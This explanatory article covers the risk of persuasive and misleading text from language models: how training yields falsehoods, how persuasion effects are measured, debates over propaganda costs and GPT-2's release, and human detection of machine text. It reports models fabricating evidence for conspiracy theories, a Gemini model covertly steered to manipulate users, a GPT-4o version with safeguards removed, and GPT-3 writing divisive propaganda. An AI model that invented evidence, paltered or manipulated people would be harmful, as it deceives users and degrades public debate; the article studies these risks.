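# Persuasive and misleading text from large language models as a risk to society

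## What the subject covers and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets it write essays, answer questions and hold conversations, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can also write propaganda, invent evidence for a false claim, or argue a case with someone for as long as they keep replying. Since OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared in 2019, researchers have studied how well such text persuades people and whether it could damage public debate.

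Someone who wants to spread the false claim that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior can use a language model to produce a thousand versions of it in an afternoon, one in the voice of a retired pilot, another in that of a worried mother. The versions share little wording, so software that looks for copied text has little to match, and a reader who sees twenty of them may conclude that twenty people came to the same suspicion separately. A model can also argue for the claim in conversation, where it can answer objections that the writer of a post could not foresee. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who began with 49% confidence in the chemtrail claim. The researchers had told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for it. The model backed the claim with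 invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, which rebutted the inventions, brought it down to 10%. Few people moved that far, and the average rise in the experiment was about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

### How a model comes to write misleading text

In the first stage of training, the developer runs passages from books, websites and forums through the program and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in each passage. The program learns to assign a probability to each possible next word given all the words so far. More precisely, it works on fragments of words, known as tokens. The training text includes advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches, conspiracy forums and medical reviews, and the program picks up their styles and arguments along with their grammar.

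A language model writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the passage and predicting again. A prompt, the text a user types in, changes what is likely to follow. For example, the model already contains phrases and arguments suited to both a tabloid column about a vaccine scare and a health-service leaflet, and the user's request determines which set is probable.

No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true. If many people have written down a misconception, the misconception is a good prediction. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the example that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis, and reports that GPT-4, now an old model, correctly answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions on a test of such errors. Prediction does favor accuracy, but only as a by-product, since much of what people write is true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues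 (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that among models with identical later training, the larger ones made more accurate claims.

After a model's first pass over large amounts of text, developers shape its behavior through further training, called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and reinforce the replies that raters prefer, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. They use the same methods to teach it to decline some requests. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and it differs a great deal between models. Costello and colleagues report that when models were instructed to argue for conspiracy theories, GPT-4o tried to do so in 97% of conversations and the later GPT-5.2 in 21%.

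Post-training can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. Theirs scored each reply by how much it was likely to change a person's mind. At every turn of a conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one.

Responsibility for a misleading text depends on what led the model to produce it, which is often a user's request. Someone who requests a thousand posts promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory knows what they are asking for, and the people misled by the posts never interact with the model.

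The push can also come from the operator, meaning the company, campaign or government that offers a chatbot to the public. Operators write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually does not see. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) steered Google's Gemini 3 Pro with system prompts that gave it a covert goal and, in one condition, also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Here the person at risk is the user, who may have come for neutral advice.

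A model can also produce a falsehood nobody asked for, such as a made-up court case or a misremembered figure. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) distinguishes these incidental falsehoods from strategic deception, in which a system that can give true answers selectively gives false ones when it has an incentive to. A request to persuade can also lead to errors. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to be persuasive and, except in one test condition, never told them to make things up. An automated fact-check still rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate.

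### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception, which means instilling a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

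A real statistic shows where these definitions work and where they become less clear. In the United States, about 6 in 10 adults who died of COVID-19 from April to August 2022 were vaccinated. *Why Do Vaccinated People Represent Most COVID-19 Deaths Right Now?* (Cox, Amin and colleagues, 2022) reports this figure and explains why it is not evidence against the vaccines. By then, 79% of adults had completed a first course, and vaccinated people were on average older and more likely to have other illnesses. If everyone were vaccinated, all deaths would be among vaccinated people. If 79% of adults account for 60% of deaths and the unvaccinated or partly vaccinated 21% account for the other 40%, the smaller group's death rate is about two and a half times as high, before adjusting for age. Official rates from late September 2022, quoted in *More deaths among vaccinated Americans not a reason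 to avoid vaccines* (Cercone, 2022), show a wider gap, with 1.32 deaths per 100,000 among unvaccinated people and 0.26 among vaccinated people without the newest booster.

A doctor who gives a patient a statistic, explains it, and recommends a booster is using rational persuasion. The patient can check and reject each step.

Suppose someone who understands the explanation posts only the statistic, hoping readers will decide the vaccines do not work. This is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, where the deceiver states something false ("the vaccine does not lower your risk of dying"), and from lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent while the other person draws the wrong conclusion. Paltering is awkward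 for fact-checkers because the post contains no false sentence to mark.

Manipulation does not require a false belief. A message could give an anxious reader a statistic with its full explanation, then press them to imagine their own funeral over and over until they book an appointment. This deceives nobody, but it gets its result through fear. It is hard to say how much fear is too much, since emotion has a proper place in health decisions. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice because many ordinary exchanges contain some of each.

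Intent is harder to judge. Cercone describes an Instagram post that paired the headline about vaccinated deaths with a caption calling the "experimental jab" pointless. The caption draws a false conclusion, so the post goes beyond paltering. But if its author believed the caption, the post was an honest mistake, and the wording doesn't show whether they did. A model may have no beliefs or intentions at all. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore define manipulative output by its method and its likely effect on a person's decision-making. Similarly, *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) has a category for technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis, which includes careless summaries as well as strategic ones. On that approach, a chatbot's summary that gives the 6 in 10 and omits the 79% is misleading, whatever the reason for the omission.

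Manipulation in this sense is a method, whether or not it succeeds. Developers who test for it therefore measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, separately from efficacy, which is how much it changes people's beliefs or actions.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive, so a post can start as disinformation and continue as ordinary misinformation when someone who believes it shares it. An influence operation is an organized, usually covert effort to shift opinion in a target population, such as a state agency running hundreds of fake accounts. Its material may be false, or true but carefully chosen. Extremist text promotes an ideology that justifies violence against a group of people or the removal of their rights, or recruits for a movement with such an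 ideology. Some extremist text contains no checkable factual claims.

### How to read a persuasive effect

Most experiments on persuasion follow one pattern. In the 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, almost 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random, some to a conversation with a model under instructions to persuade them, others to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone gave the rating again. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

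persuasive effect = average final rating in the persuaded group − average final rating in the comparison group

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else, so the conversation probably caused any gap between them at the end. Researchers include a comparison group because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers, even without any persuasion. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because researchers can account for each person's starting view.

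Some participants in these studies instead read a single fixed message of about 200 words and could not reply to it. For the conversations, the researchers also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an immediate effect of 12.9 points for conversations with AI, among participants who were later surveyed again. This means people who had argued with the AI ended, on average, 12.9 points closer to full agreement than people who had chatted with a model about a neutral topic. A typical participant who would otherwise have answered 45 answered about 58.

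An average shift of 12.9 points could come from everyone shifting by 12.9 points, or from one person in four shifting by about 52 while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that 12.9% of people changed their minds. The share of people who changed sides is a separate measure. Across these experiments, 48% of those who had at first opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, including any who would have switched anyway.

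The size of an effect also depends on when it is measured. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. This interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, lies wholly above zero, so a small part of the effect had probably lasted.

Studies that report effects in points do not always measure them against the same baseline. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read information cards that favored one side, so the effect is what a conversation adds beyond reading slanted material. Costello and colleagues had no comparison group and reported the change from before the conversation to after it, relying on earlier findings that people barely change their views when they talk with a model about something unrelated.

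### Harm to a person and harm to public discourse

The participant who came away 99% sure about chemtrails was harmed as an individual, by holding a false belief until it was corrected and by anything they might have done because of it. Harm to public discourse is damage to the shared conditions of debate, such as trust, common facts and an accurate picture of what other people think. Either kind of harm can occur without much of the other. A thousand chemtrail posts might convert almost nobody and still lead readers to greatly overestimate how many of their neighbors believe in chemtrails, or to habitually doubt that strangers online are people. Harm also depends on how many people see a text, and it is hard to determine how individual effects add up across a population. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated the effect of more than 13,000 Facebook posts on people's willingness to take a COVID-19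 vaccine, in work described in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive to a person who saw them. But unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about the vaccines, many of them factually accurate, had 46 times the total impact because so many more people saw them. People also do not pass on everything they believe. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations that raised belief in a conspiracy theory had little effect on what participants were willing to post about it.

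## Three views of the danger

Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is that language models can write persuasive and misleading text. Some think the models put public debate at risk by removing the main cost of running a propaganda campaign. Others think the fear is exaggerated, because false content has always been plentiful and most people see little of it. A third group thinks models can inform people as well as mislead them, so the outcome depends on who controls the widely used models and how they build them. These views overlap, and some of their proponents have revised their arguments since 2023.

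### Models remove the labor limit on propaganda

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, made a detailed early case for concern. It uses Camille François's scheme, which divides an influence operation into actors, behaviors and content. Actors are the people behind a campaign, who often pose as someone else. Behaviors are their techniques, such as running automated accounts or hiring workers to click on posts. Content is the material they spread. Analysts examine all three because one part of a deceptive campaign can be genuine. For example, real activists may use automated accounts, and a fake account may spread a true story.

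For actors, the argument is about cost. A campaign needs many invented people and a steady supply of things for them to say, and its organizers used to pay someone to write all of it. Goldstein and colleagues compare that cost with the cost of having a model write the posts and a person check them. Let w be the hourly wage, L_h the number of posts a person can write in an hour, L_r the number a person can review in an hour, c the cost of generating one post, and p the share of generated posts that are good enough to use. The cost of each usable post is then:

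if people write the posts: w / L_h

if a model writes them and people review them: (c + w / L_r) / p

The second cost includes a division by p because a campaign that can use only one post in five has to generate and review five to get one. For an organizer who uses an existing model, c is close to zero. The wage then cancels out, and the model is cheaper whenever

L_r / L_h > 1 / p

If one in five of the model's posts is usable, the model saves money as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. If nine in ten are usable, reading a post needs to be only slightly faster than writing one. The proportion saved is the same whether an operation pays its staff very little or pays them well.

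Goldstein and colleagues conclude that more groups will find propaganda worth attempting. One researcher had already fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 messages there. Goldstein and colleagues also expect firms that sell influence campaigns to gain business. Many of these firms look like ordinary marketing companies, so an AI developer that screens its customers would probably accept them.

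Cheaper text also changes how propagandists behave. They often try a message on one platform before spreading it on others, and a model lets them try many more versions. They can flood a government agency with fake comments during a public consultation. A website could show readers a different article for each combination of age, region and political leaning, more versions than a human staff could write. The biggest change from past practice is conversation, in which a chatbot poses as a social media user or support agent and argues with each target separately.

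As for content, models could help propagandists who do not know their audience's language or culture. They could also prevent the mistakes that exposed earlier operations. Investigators often found networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists. Its staff plagiarized one another's articles, and an editor at another publication noticed. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake accounts, later hired real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Those journalists looked into their employer, and the operation came to light. Propagandists with a model that writes a new article in seconds do not need to plagiarize or hire journalists.

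In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues did not know whether models would learn to persuade people in long conversations. In experiments published in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than expert humans in text. They extend the argument from the cost of propaganda to who holds power. Elections, lobbying and fundraising are contests of persuasion, and winning them has depended partly on having a good case and talented advocates, but could come to depend on having the best model. Rich companies, campaigns and states might then gain a still larger advantage. Even if every side had equal access, power could pass to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.

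These researchers also state the limits of their case. Goldstein and colleagues say a campaign needs four things: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that comes to believe it. Their inequality covers only the cost of writing the text. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms can shut out fake accounts, and that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. They also note that few people outside a paid study will argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length of the conversations they studied. On the other hand, they say cheap advocacy could help a small charity compete with a large one.

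### Demand and distribution are the limits

A false story has no effect until someone sees it, and *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone with an internet connection can already find false stories for free, yet the average user consumes very few. A small, very active group consumes most of them. Its members have the same access as everyone else, but they are more partisan or trust institutions less. Conspiracy theories likewise have more believers in more corrupt countries, although people everywhere can read them online. On this view, extra supply would matter only if many people wanted false stories and could not find any.

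A second limit is attention, since new posts have to compete with everything else online for the same few hours of a person's day. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay on elections by Simon and Altay (2025), applies this to the fear that text from models will crowd reliable information out of public debate. They point out that most people get their news from a handful of sources they know. A flood of text from unfamiliar sources would reach few of these people, and it would confuse them only if they no longer knew whom to trust.

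Simon and Altay accept that better fakes may help liars more than newsrooms, because a newspaper that publishes invented material risks its readers' trust, while a propagandist has little reputation to lose. But they doubt that quality is what makes misinformation succeed. People have been able to doctor photographs convincingly for decades, yet propagandists still mostly use real pictures with false captions or simply lie. These methods work well enough when the story supports what an audience already believes. The source also matters more than production quality, and a model cannot give an unknown account the reputation of an established broadcaster. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a sharp one from an account they don't know.

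Simon, Altay and Mercier add an argument based on the ratio of reliable to misleading content. Suppose a person sees 50 reliable items for every misleading one. If misleading items become 10% more appealing, the person sees about 0.1 more of them. Reliable items would need to become only 0.2% more appealing to add the same amount. By their figures, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before it added more misinformation than reliable news to what people see. The calculation gives equal weight to one false item and one true item, which is doubtful when the false item persuades someone to refuse a treatment. It also counts only identifiably misleading content as misinformation, so the factually accurate posts that discouraged vaccination on Facebook would mostly count as reliable.

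A model can write a different message for every voter, but a campaign still has to find those voters, buy advertising to reach them and hold their interest. It also needs current information about each voter, and the data it has is often incomplete or out of date. Simon and Altay note that many campaigns barely use the targeting tools they already have, because their staff lack the time or skill or prefer to follow their instincts.

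People who do receive a message are hard to persuade. They compare a new claim with what they already believe and consider who is making it, and they tend to change their views slightly and briefly. Campaigns, candidates and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, yet researchers struggle to detect any effect of advertising on votes. Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to chatbots that people treat as friends. Couples talk for years and trust each other deeply, but there is little evidence that partners argue each other into new political views. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them. To change a user's politics, a chatbot would have to be more persuasive than a spouse. This comparison may understate the risk on unfamiliar topics, where people have no settled loyalties.

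The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan hold a similar position. They reviewed *WIRED* magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world. Simon and Altay quote their findings that half the uses were not deceptive and that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also concluded that demand for misleading material explains the problem better than supply.

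Simon and Altay have changed their view of persuasion through conversation. In 2023, they and Mercier mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. By July 2025, Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with models can change opinions on many topics, and they devoted a section to relationships with AI. They now question whether people would have such conversations without being paid, and how much it would cost to attract them.

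They also think the alarm itself does harm, and they compare it to earlier panics about new media. Constant warnings that nothing is trustworthy can reduce trust in accurate news, and attention to AI can distract from politicians who lie or officials who obstruct voting. The 2023 essay acknowledges that its evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, and the 2025 essay leaves out authoritarian states. Their argument is weaker where people have few trusted sources.

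### The outcome depends on who controls the models

A health service or a fact-checker can use the same persuasive model as a propagandist. Costello and colleagues therefore call persuasion "dual-use", meaning it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Three of them, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, had reported in a 2024 paper that conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They ran their 2026 experiments with other colleagues to test whether models are more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones.

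There were reasons to hope that language models would help accurate claims prevail. People are better at recognizing strong arguments than their reputation for gullibility suggests, and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. Once models make arguments very easy to produce, the better argument, usually the accurate one, should win more often. Simon and Altay similarly suggested in 2025 that models may persuade best when arguing for positions with solid evidence, although they regarded the link between accuracy and persuasion as unsettled.

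The opposing argument is that a claim only has to look like a fact to persuade. A model in conversation can produce a dozen statistics in a few minutes, and the reader has no practical way to check each one. A dishonest advocate therefore has an advantage over an honest one, because it can invent whatever would be most convincing instead of relying on evidence that exists. Costello and colleagues concluded from their experiments that this kind of persuasion is "truth-blind" from the listener's side.

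If listeners cannot filter out falsehoods, Costello and colleagues want the people who design and deploy the models to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues, who worry more about concentrated power, agree. A developer can train a model to refuse to argue for a false claim, and an operator can instruct it to use only accurate evidence. Requiring accurate evidence should weaken the case for a false conclusion more than the case for a true one, because a false conclusion has fewer accurate facts to support it. Costello and colleagues stress that developers must build such restraints deliberately, since the three other recent models compared with GPT-5.2 usually promoted the conspiracy theories when told to.

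A rule requiring accurate evidence doesn't prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues distinguish between an argument's local truth, meaning whether each claim in it is correct, and its global truth, meaning whether its conclusion is correct. The bare statistic about deaths among vaccinated people is only locally true. To prevent paltering, a developer has to judge whole arguments, which requires a view about which conclusions are true.

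The emphasis on control also changes the argument about distribution. A company whose chatbot people already consult doesn't have to find an audience, as a propagandist does. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week. Costello and colleagues warn that if the designers of search engines, chatbots, tutors or companions told their models to mislead, the models would comply and would probably succeed. Simon and Altay cannot rule this out, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that the company would then face public anger and legal action. Their expectation is less reassuring about paltering, which is designed to be hard to notice.

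Two objections remain. First, propagandists can choose which model to use. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and modify, and Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been trained away. Restraint by the large companies therefore protects people who use their chatbots more than people who read covert posts. Second, a company that decides which conclusions its model may argue for is exercising the influence that Hackenburg and colleagues fear could pass to the suppliers of AI. Because the safeguard and the danger both involve control over what the model will say, much depends on whether outsiders can see how the company uses that control.

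Costello and colleagues shifted their emphasis during 2026. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and the current title adds the condition "unless it is truth constrained". They also see some hope in people's reluctance to post the conspiracy theories they have come to believe, perhaps because they worry about their reputations. Chatbots that correct falsehoods might then influence what circulates online more than chatbots that spread them, even if both are equally good at changing minds.

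### Where the views part

These researchers all now accept that models can write convincing propaganda and that talking with one can change people's minds in a study. They still disagree on seven questions.

One point of disagreement is the value of better writing. A text can pass as human and still persuade nobody, so whether readers and investigators can recognize a model's writing is a separate question from whether that writing changes opinions. Part of Goldstein and colleagues' case depends only on the writing being hard to recognize, since an operation that investigators cannot find can continue for longer. Simon and Altay could accept that and still expect little harm.

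The dispute over chatbot conversations is partly about why they persuade people. If a chatbot persuades mainly by supplying facts and apparent facts, controlling its claims will limit much of its influence. A rule about accuracy will limit it much less if people are persuaded because the chatbot is patient, agreeable or seems to understand them.

Hackenburg and colleagues are most concerned with whether models persuade better than humans, because a campaign that can buy a more persuasive advocate than any person has a reason to replace its staff. But a model slightly worse than a skilled canvasser could still change politics by being available to everyone at once. A model could also persuade better than the best people and change little, if those people have little effect themselves.

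Costello and colleagues' case depends on whether true claims are much more persuasive than false ones. If they are, easily produced arguments would improve public debate with little help from developers. The smaller the difference, the more the quality of debate depends on safeguards.

Simon and Altay disagree with the others most sharply about reach. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) explain that a person must receive a message before they can accept it. A chatbot that convinces one in ten of the 1,000 people who talk to it gains 100 supporters. An advertisement that convinces only one in 1,000 but reaches a million people gains 1,000. In May 2025 Chen and colleagues judged that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to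 them. They expected the risk to increase as more people used chatbots.

It is also unclear how individual effects add up. Two campaigns with equally good models may cancel each other out, or a small difference between them may decide a close election. A campaign like the thousand chemtrail posts can harm public discourse even if it persuades almost nobody. Simon and Altay's argument that few people see such material counters this concern, but their argument that voters are hard to persuade does not.

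The last disagreement is about whether the people who build and use these models will restrain themselves. Costello and colleagues have shown that a developer can make a capable model hard to misuse in this way. Whether other developers will do so depends on their incentives, since a company may lose customers if its model refuses too much. Goldstein and colleagues asked in 2023 whether governments or industries would agree not to use models for propaganda. Such an agreement would have to cover the people who run influence operations as well as the companies that build the models, and the operators have the least reason to join.

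## Whether single written messages deceive or sway readers

In the earliest tests of propaganda written by language models, people read a short article or post once and answered questions about it. Researchers first asked whether the text seemed credible and whether a human had written it. Most experiments on whether such text changed readers' opinions came later.

### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it

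OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only a much smaller version.

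GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but often did worse on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI picked the examples in its announcement by hand, and a propagandist could select drafts the same way. If each draft independently has a 50% chance of being usable, at least one of four will be usable about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

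The decision divided researchers, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, an essay from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work harder for others to check. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. They wanted the field to develop rules for publishing research with harmful uses, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

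Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued for publishing the whole model. He reasoned that public awareness protects people from deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, but not from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. Knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a strange picture, whereas Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs to great effect because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang expected the public to become skeptical of machine-written text too, and thought an open release would spread awareness of it faster.

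Zhang also thought GPT-2 wrote too incoherently to be dangerous. In one of OpenAI's samples, a story about unicorns in the Andes, the animals appear to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. He later corrected part of this argument. He had linked to the wrong page of samples, and GPT-2's unselected writing was much closer to the selected examples than he had thought.

An opposing essay in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the comparison with Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to settle the question. It also argued that judging the risk required people from several fields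 who knew the history of earlier threats.

Withholding the model could only delay its spread. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work, and by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and others. OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in May, August and November so that people could study each one before the next appeared.

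### Early surveys of credibility

OpenAI's six-month follow-up on GPT-2, from August 2019, reported survey results from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated samples and chosen which ones readers saw, to imitate a working disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects GPT-2 and a human editor together. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

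Three months later, OpenAI drew a different conclusion from a comparison of model sizes. When it announced the full release of GPT-2, it reported that readers had rated the text's credibility at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the second raised credibility by less than a third as much as the first. Because the 774-million version was already public, OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would give propagandists little additional help. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda.

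*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) describes an experiment with the same three sizes of GPT-2 and readers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some read a *New York Times* story about North Korea, and others read versions that GPT-2 had written from a prompt of one or two sentences. The first stage had 125 people per version, so a result near 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The researchers surveyed readers of the three models on different dates, so some of the gap between model sizes could come from differences in who answered.

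A credibility score measures whether a reader finds an article believable. Someone can find an article believable but still learn nothing new from it or disagree with its conclusion. A reader can also suspect that a machine wrote an article and still think it is accurate.

### Whether readers can tell who wrote a text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports a test of whether readers could tell generated news articles from real ones. The researchers gave models of different sizes the headlines and subtitles of 25 stories from newser.com and had them write matching articles of about 200 words. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mix of real and generated articles and judged how likely it was that a human or a machine had written each one. They could also answer "I don't know", which the researchers excluded when calculating accuracy.

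Readers trying to tell model-written articles from human-written ones would score 50% by guessing. They scored 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, so most of them were paying attention. They scored 76% on the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% on the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the largest model ran from 49% to 54%, which includes the score expected from guessing. Readers spent longer on articles from larger models but judged them less accurately. Accuracy on the largest model was again 52% when the test was repeated with articles of about 500 words, although earlier work had suggested that readers do better with more text.

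GPT-3's most convincing article reported a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of those who gave an answer correctly identified it as machine-written. The easiest to spot was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo. In it, a television host tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind, yet only 61% recognized the article as machine-written. A program selected the articles, so the results don't reflect a human editor's choices.

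*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the field, cites Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani on people's trouble recognizing tweets by GPT-3. It also describes a test in which graduate students in artificial intelligence tried to find the place where a model had taken over from a human writer. They found it 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their training may have helped, and the models in that test were much smaller than GPT-3.

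A more recent test supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate news fragments on two scales, one for whether a human or a machine wrote them and one for whether they were legitimate or fake. They used separate scales because a machine can accurately paraphrase a true story. Participants gave human and machine writing similar ratings on both scales. Fragments by each of the six models scored close to the midpoint between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The six included two small models, with 7 billion parameters each, that anyone can download, and GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model by 2026.

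However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If that proportion also holds for the 2,318 ratings in the analysis, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The reported numbers also conflict, because the paper states that each of the 1,054 participants rated at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 ratings rather than 2,318. The study is consistent with the earlier findings but adds little to them.

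Participants who described themselves as more familiar with fake news identified the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. They may have been more skilled or just more suspicious, since a person who always answers "machine" will nearly always be right when almost every text comes from a machine. Loth and colleagues also found one group of people who distrusted most of what they read, whoever had written it, and another who trusted most of it. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake".

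These results count against Zhang's argument that awareness would protect the public. People in the GPT-3 test knew that a machine might have written any article they read, and they still could not pick out the best model's articles. Awareness may only add to the general distrust that worries Simon and Altay.

Software can detect some machine-written text that people miss. With the full GPT-2, OpenAI released a detector that caught about 95% of the model's output, but OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds flags 95 of the machine-written posts, but also 495 genuine ones. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI thought a working system might need, it would wrongly flag about 10. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew.

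### Six jobs in a disinformation campaign

Recognition tests use ordinary news, but a disinformation campaign needs several kinds of writing. In CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and his co-authors tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in such campaigns. OpenAI had given them free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public. People wrote the prompts and edited or selected the results, an arrangement the report calls a "human-machine team".

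| Task | What GPT-3 had to produce | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many different short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story that fits a given worldview, from a prompt such as a headline | Good, and consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new tone and conclusion | Reasonably good with little supervision, in a small test |
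| Seeding | A new story that could start a conspiracy theory | An easy imitation of QAnon's style, with unknown effect on potential followers |
| Wedging | Messages to members of a racial, religious or other group, meant to prompt an action or deepen divisions | Credible messages within minutes when people helped, but with stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views, some of them suited to the reader's politics | Changed survey answers on two issues when people selected the messages |

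GPT-3 needed the least help with repetition. Buchanan told Axios, in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), that the model's real power was its ability to work at scale. GPT-3 was worse at keeping a long narrative focused, and it tended to adopt extreme views. CSET thought these faults mattered less in disinformation than in other writing. A newspaper would reject an article that wandered or took an extreme position, but a short propaganda post can still work with either fault.

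CSET mostly assessed the quality of the writing, which does not establish whether it would sway readers. For example, CSET's tests included an imitation of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on cryptic anonymous posts, but a convincing copy of the style may attract no followers. Most invented conspiracy theories presumably attract none, whether a person or a machine writes them.

To test persuasion, CSET surveyed people about withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. After respondents saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to the sanctions doubled. A doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, so it can't be compared directly with effects reported in percentage points. The result also reflects the judgment of the people who chose the messages.

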